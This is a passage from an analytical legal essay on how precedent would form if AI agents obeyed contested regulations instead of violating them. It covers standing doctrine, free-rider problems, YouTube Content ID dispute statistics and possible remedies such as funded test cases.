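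Agents that escalated their doubts could give an appeals court a reason to act quickly. They would obey the judge's ruling but record every transaction it stopped, so the court could learn within days whether the ruling had affected forty firms or forty thousand. Those numbers would probably be more reliable than the agents' opinions of the ruling, which might all come from the same model.

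## Could challenges brought by people replace violations?

An AI agent's record of its doubts has no effect on the law until somebody takes the question to court. People who broke a rule often didn't have to start the case, because an agency fined them or a prosecutor charged them. If AI agents prevent the violations, someone must bring a human-initiated challenge instead, which is a lawsuit that a person or organisation brings against a law or an official reading without first breaking it. The thermostat owner would have to choose to sue, pay a lawyer and show that he has standing. The agency would have had to justify a fine, but without a violation it could wait for him to sue.

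### Obeying a law and still challenging it

In *Poe v. Ullman*, the US Supreme Court turned away Connecticut patients whom nobody had charged. It has since become more willing to hear challenges from people who have obeyed the law in question. *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014) concerned an Ohio statute that made certain false statements about candidates a crime. In 2010 Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, accused Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus complained to the Ohio Elections Commission, and a panel voted two to one that there was probable cause to believe the group had broken the law. He withdrew his complaint after losing the election, so the commission never decided whether the group had broken the law.

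The group continued its lawsuit against the statute. The lower courts dismissed it, partly because the group insisted its claim was true, so it seemed unlikely to be punished for lying. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a challenger has enough of an injury to sue if he intends to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the statute arguably forbids, and if he faces a credible threat of enforcement. He doesn't have to confess that he will break the law. The threat was credible because the commission had already acted against the group, anyone with knowledge of a violation could complain, and the commission handled about 20 to 80 such complaints a year.

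A second group, COAST, had held back a similar email after seeing what happened to the first. The Court let it sue as well, which is encouraging for firms whose agents obey. But COAST's fear was credible because the first group had spoken out and faced proceedings, and because COAST had itself been before the commission. The Court compared it to the plaintiff in *Steffel v. Thompson* (1974), who stopped handing out leaflets against the Vietnam War when police threatened to arrest him. Police did arrest his companion, who carried on. In both cases, the cautious party could sue partly because someone else had taken the risk.

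The Ohio challenge did change the law. After the case went back to the lower courts, a federal judge struck down the statute in 2014, and an appeals court agreed in 2016.

A company can also sue while doing exactly what its opponent demands. Synagis, a drug that protects young children from respiratory infections, brought in more than 80% of MedImmune's sales revenue. Genentech wrote to MedImmune that a new patent covered the drug and that it expected royalties. MedImmune thought the patent was invalid, but if it refused to pay and lost in court, it could face triple damages and be barred from selling Synagis. MedImmune paid under protest and asked a court to declare that it owed nothing.

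The appeals court for patent cases had ruled that a licensee who keeps paying has no reason to fear a lawsuit and so cannot bring a case. In *MedImmune v. Genentech* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected that rule by eight votes to one. Justice Antonin Scalia relied on cases about threats by the government, in which someone who avoids prosecution by obeying a law can still challenge it in court. He applied the same reasoning to a threat from a private company. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that MedImmune, the licensee, had removed any threat of a lawsuit by paying and so had no real dispute. Even under the majority's rule, a judge "may" declare the parties' rights but does not have to, so a challenger who complies can still be refused a hearing.

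### What if the software would never break the rule?

If the thermostat owner sues, the agency's lawyer could argue that he can't really intend to fit thermostats, because the AI agent that books his jobs rejects them all. But the owner's own plans should matter, and he can prove them with a list of the customers he turned away and a written instruction to accept such jobs as soon as a court allows them. On Scalia's reasoning, it shouldn't matter whether he avoids the fine through software or self-restraint.

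The owner also has to show that the agency caused his loss and that winning would end it. If his agent refuses the work because the agency threatens fines, he can probably show both. An agent that defers to courts would start booking thermostat jobs as soon as he won. But if the developer built the agent to follow the strictest reading in any state, the agency's lawyer can blame the developer for the lost work. The agent might also keep refusing the jobs after he won, so a judge could reasonably doubt that winning would end his loss.

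The threat will probably become harder to prove over time. Ohio's commission had a record of complaints, but an agency that everyone obeys has no recent fines for a challenger to cite. After ten years without fines, its lawyer could point to the same lack of enforcement that defeated the patients in *Poe*. The owner could write to the agency and ask whether it would fine him for a particular job. If it says no, he can do the job. If it says yes or refuses to answer, that helps him show a threat. In the Ohio case, the U.S. Supreme Court gave weight to the state's failure to promise that it wouldn't enforce the law against the groups.

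He could also rely on the cost of obeying. The same opinion cites a 1988 case in which booksellers challenged a Virginia law on displaying material harmful to children before anyone had enforced it. They had testified that complying would be costly. An owner who loses $4,000 a year to a bulletin has a similar complaint. These rules apply to federal courts, and state courts set their own, but an owner who sued soon after the bulletin appeared would have a reasonable chance of a hearing in either.

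### How many lawsuits would it take?

Some invented numbers give a rough idea of how many people would have to bring challenges. Suppose that a doubtful law governs 1,000,000 acts a year, that 2% of them depart from the official reading, that 1% of those departures lead to legal action, and that 5% of those actions lead to a precedent. The table compares a world where people carry out all the acts with one where AI agents carry out 90% of them and always defer to the official reading.

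| | People do everything | AI agents do 90% and defer |
|---|---|---|
| Acts that people decide on | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Departures from the official reading | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Legal actions | 200 | 20 |
| Precedents | 10 | 1 |

To make up for the nine missing precedents, the agents could report their doubts. If they flag 2% of their 900,000 acts a year, they send 18,000 reports. Suppose courts agree to hear half of the resulting lawsuits, and a fifth of those they hear lead to a precedent. One lawsuit in ten then produces a precedent, so nine precedents take 90 lawsuits, or one for every 200 reports.

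This looks easy compared with the old arrangement, in which officials or opponents had to pursue one departure in 100. It also depends little on how well the agents recognise doubt. If they miss half the doubtful acts, one report in 100 must lead to a lawsuit. The courts' willingness to hear cases matters more. If they hear only a tenth of the lawsuits, and a twentieth of the cases heard lead to a precedent, it takes 1,800 lawsuits to produce nine precedents, or one lawsuit for every ten reports.

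Many of the reports would repeat one another. If the 18,000 reports concern 60 legal questions, then one lawsuit per question would produce about six precedents a year. But if the 300 reports on each question come from different firms, each firm can wait for another to sue.

### Everyone gains and one firm pays

A precedent helps everyone in the same position, including people who paid nothing towards it. Suppose an appeal on the thermostat question costs $60,000 and has a 40% chance of getting the bulletin rejected. For an owner who loses $4,000 a year, winning would be worth $20,000 over five years, so his expected gain is $8,000, far less than the appeal would cost him. The 3,000 firms in the trade together can expect to gain $24 million, and splitting the cost would take only $20 from each. But each firm is better off if the others pay, which economists call a free-rider problem.

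AI agents make the free-riding worse in one respect. If every firm's agent adopts a new ruling overnight, the firm that paid for the lawsuit has no head start on its competitors. Some of the customers it hoped to win back will go to firms that stayed out of court.

Violators are also tempted to let someone else fight. An owner who faces a $300 fine can pay it, stop fitting thermostats and hope that a bolder firm will appeal. But he has to decide whether to contest the fine, because he will lose by default if he ignores it, while an owner whose agent quietly obeys can put off the decision indefinitely. A violator also has less work to do, because the agency has already chosen a case, stated its position and started the proceedings.

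#### What other people gain from a victory

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025) reduced what outsiders can gain before a case reaches an appeal court. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to stop recognising children born in the United States as citizens if their mother was in the country unlawfully or temporarily and their father was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Individuals, organisations and states sued, and three district judges each blocked the order for everyone in the country. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that federal judges probably lack the power to issue such universal injunctions. It limited the judges' orders to what was needed to give complete relief to each plaintiff with standing.

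People who did not sue can still benefit incidentally from a court order. SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the Court, gives the example of an order to end a nuisance, which helps the neighbours as well as the person who sued. The Court described the class action as the proper way to protect a large group. The group's members must share common questions and be too numerous to join individually, and their representatives must have typical claims and protect everyone's interests. According to *Trump v CASA*, an online guide to the ruling, a judge in New Hampshire approved a nationwide class thirteen days after the ruling. That lawsuit reached the Supreme Court, which ruled against the citizenship order in 2026.

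The citizenship case is strong evidence that challenges brought by people can settle an important question of law. The parents had broken no rule, and they could not have broken the one they challenged, because it applied to officials. But each family had a child's citizenship at stake, and national organisations and state governments were also challenging the rule. A lawyer would have much less reason to take a case from the thermostat trade.

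If state courts followed *CASA*, one owner's victory at trial would protect only his own firm. That could reduce free-riding, because other firms would have to join the lawsuit to get the same protection. But the agency could also avoid a precedent by declining to appeal, leaving that firm alone and enforcing the bulletin against the other 2,999. Those firms' agents would presumably keep obeying the bulletin, since the judge's order would not cover them.

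### What happens to 2.5 billion copyright claims

YouTube already runs a system in which software applies one side's view of the law and people who disagree have to object. Its Content ID program compares uploaded videos with files that copyright owners, such as film studios and record companies, have supplied. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video or collect the advertising money, which owners choose in over 90% of cases. The uploader can dispute the claim, for instance because they think their use was fair.

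YouTube uploaders disputed only 0.51% of 2025's Content ID copyright claims, or 12.8 million, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* (2026). They won 67% of these disputes, and those who lost and appealed within YouTube's process won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached the last stage, where YouTube restores the video unless the copyright owner goes to court. Fewer than 1% of those claims led to a lawsuit, which means fewer than 107 lawsuits, or less than one for every 120,000 disputes.

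If agents' reports led to lawsuits at that rate, 18,000 reports a year would produce about one lawsuit every seven years. If one lawsuit in ten led to a precedent, the reports would replace the nine missing precedents a year with one every 67 years.

The comparison exaggerates the problem. At the last stage of YouTube's process, the copyright owner has to sue or the uploader wins. Most claims are worth very little money, and many of the undisputed ones are surely correct. But the system shows how a large number of disagreements can end without adding anything to the law. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021) explains that the claimant reviews the dispute and has 30 days to respond. When uploaders won, nobody published a reason that the next uploader could cite. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, which covers the second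 half of 2023, says that these uploaders won because claimants either gave up the claim or missed the deadline.

We also can't infer from the 67% success rate how many of the other claims were mistaken, since people with good arguments are more likely to object. If even 1% of the undisputed claims were wrong, that would be about 25 million mistakes, nearly three times the number that uploaders corrected. EFF, a digital rights group, was unimpressed by YouTube's first figures in 2021, arguing that users lack the time and money to lobby for improvements and have nowhere else to go.

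People object more often when they lose more. Copyright owners can also use an ordinary web form to ask YouTube to take a video down. In 2025, uploaders contested 9.9% of the resulting removals with a counter-notice, a formal statement that the removal was a mistake, which is about nineteen times the rate for Content ID claims. The stakes probably explain part of the gap, because a removal takes down the whole video. But YouTube judged that more than 6% of the web form requests came from people who probably didn't own the copyright, so uploaders had more false claims to contest.

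Even within Content ID, people disputed 1.13% of the claims made by hand in 2024 and 0.54% of the automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* (2025). Owners may use manual claims for harder cases, such as short clips, where the uploader has a better defence. People may also be more inclined to argue with a person than with a machine. If so, they might challenge a refusal by an AI agent less often than the same refusal by an inspector.

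### Could AI make lawsuits cheap enough?

If AI makes legal work cheaper, as Thompson forecasts, challengers might be able to avoid the free-rider problem. The thermostat owner can expect to gain $8,000 from a lawsuit. If AI reduced the cost of suing from $60,000 to $6,000, he would have a reason to do so even if nobody else contributed. If more people then represented themselves in court, using software to draft their papers, they might bring many of the missing challenges.

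The thermostat owner may not be able to join them. Federal courts, and most state courts above the small-claims level, require a company to appear through a lawyer. A person without a lawyer can sue for himself, but federal courts won't let him represent a class. If he loses and appeals, the judges will usually decide his case in an opinion that sets no precedent. Self-represented lawsuits could therefore multiply without adding much to the law. They could even slow the law's development if judges had to spend time checking invented citations.

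The copyright figures offer a weak test of whether better drafting tools make people more willing to object. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million claims in the first half of 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* (2021), or 0.48% of the 772 million claims that EFF cites. Chatbots that can draft a fair use argument became common over the next four years, and the rate in 2025 was 0.51%. But a YouTube dispute was never hard to write, so we can infer little from this about lawsuits, where drafting is a much larger part of the cost.

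An agent can't solve the problem by hiring a plaintiff either. Kolt mentions websites such as Rent-A-Human, where AI agents can pay people to do things in the physical world. But a person hired to sue over the bulletin would have no injury of his own, because he wouldn't have a thermostat business and his fee wouldn't count as an injury.

### What equal numbers would leave out

Suppose that people did bring the 90 lawsuits, and that courts issued ten precedents a year as before. These would still be different precedents.

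Fewer of these challenges would rest on actual events. In the Ohio case, the U.S. Supreme Court was willing to proceed because the question was purely legal and more facts wouldn't clarify it. That is arguably true of whether a state may punish political lies. But the question of whether "electrical installation" should cover a 24-volt wire depends partly on how often unlicensed work causes damage, and years of obedience would leave no recent examples. Without that evidence, a judge may defer to the agency's safety experts. She may also uphold a rule in general that she would have rejected for a particular job.

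Some of this evidence is available elsewhere. The owner could bring repair records from a neighbouring state that doesn't require a licence, or the agency could permit a few hundred trial installations and publish the results. Neither source exists if every state requires a licence and no agency wants to run a trial.

The people in court would also be different. Susan B. Anthony List and COAST were advocacy groups, and MedImmune was a drug company defending its main product. But prosecutors sometimes create precedents by charging people who would never have thought of suing. In 1998 police in Houston arrested John Lawrence and Tyron Garner under a Texas law against sex between men. The two had not planned a test case, but gay rights lawyers took their case, and in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) the Supreme Court struck down the law.

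Before *Lawrence*, people who had not been arrested tried to challenge the same Texas law. In *State v. Morales* (1994), the Texas Supreme Court refused to decide their civil lawsuit because the state wasn't prosecuting anyone and the plaintiffs could not show a harm that a civil court could prevent. In *Lawrence*, an arrest and a $200 fine removed that obstacle, much as an arrest and a fine had for Griswold and Buxton in Connecticut. AI agents would hardly have prevented the conduct in *Lawrence*, but the two Texas cases show that willing challengers may not be enough when no one is prosecuted.

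Organised challengers have some advantages over people who happen to violate a rule. They can choose a sympathetic plaintiff, a clear set of facts and a good moment to sue. When a violation is prosecuted, the prosecutor may choose the least appealing defendant she can find, and the court may then make a bad rule because it dislikes him. But an organisation also chooses which questions to leave alone. If the trade association's largest members already employ licensed electricians, it may never fund a challenge to the bulletin.

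Finally, lawsuits by people who obeyed would lack the force that Bickel saw in open disobedience. Congress would not have learned much about Greensboro from agents' records of lost business, because the students there bought very little and were protesting segregation.

### Ways to find more challengers

The most direct remedy is to pay for test cases. The Australian Taxation Office already covers some taxpayers' legal costs in disputes with the office when a ruling would clarify the law for many others. At $60,000 each, the 90 lawsuits in the example would cost $5.4 million a year, or $600,000 for each new precedent. If the developers or users of AI agents paid these costs, they would add $6 to each of the 900,000 acts, which is a lot for booking a thermostat job but very little for approving a pension scheme. Careful selection could cut the cost. If half of the lawsuits that courts heard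 led to a precedent, instead of a fifth, 36 lawsuits would produce as many precedents.

Whoever runs the fund can protect an official reading by refusing to pay for challenges to it. An agency might pay only for cases it expects to win, so an independent panel should choose which cases to fund. The panel could start with the questions that affected the most firms, according to the agents' reports.

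Legislatures can also require a government that loses a case to pay the winner's lawyer. The US Equal Access to Justice Act does this for small businesses that defeat the federal government, unless the government's position was "substantially justified", meaning roughly that a reasonable person could have held it. The government can often meet that test when the law is doubtful, so the statute helps least in the cases that would do the most to clarify the law. A fee rule meant for doubtful readings would have to pay the winner even when the agency's mistake was honest and reasonable.

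Wider standing would help little if few people sued. If courts heard nine in ten of the lawsuits in the example instead of half, nine lawsuits would produce 1.6 precedents instead of 0.9, and it would take 50 to produce the nine that are missing. People who can't afford to sue gain nothing from permission to do so, unless someone else can sue for them. Since the early 1980s, India's Supreme Court has let public-spirited people bring cases on behalf of those too poor to come to court. The US Constitution prevents Congress from allowing standing that broad in federal courts, though states can allow broader standing in their own courts. The objection to broad standing is that people with no stake in a case may argue it badly, or may use the courts to reopen disputes they lost in the legislature.

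American drug law has a more inventive solution. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a company that wants to sell a cheap copy of a patented drug can notify the patent owner that it considers the patent invalid. The law treats the company's application to sell the drug as an infringement, so the owner can sue and a court can rule before the company takes the risk of selling it. The first company to make such a challenge can also get 180 days without competition from other copies, a reward that free-riders don't share. One drawback of the reward is that some patent owners have paid the first challenger to drop the case.

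A licensing statute could borrow the idea of an artificial violation. The thermostat owner would file a notice describing a job he wanted to do, and the agency would have to defend its bulletin in court within, say, 90 days or lose the power to fine him for that kind of work. His agent would have no reason to refuse to prepare the notice, because filing it would be legal. But copyright owners on YouTube face a similar choice and almost never sue. An agency that expected to lose could also stay out of court. The few firms that filed notices would then be free to do the work, while every other firm's agent kept obeying the bulletin. To prevent that, the statute would have to require publication of each notice and withdraw the bulletin for everyone if the agency failed to answer.
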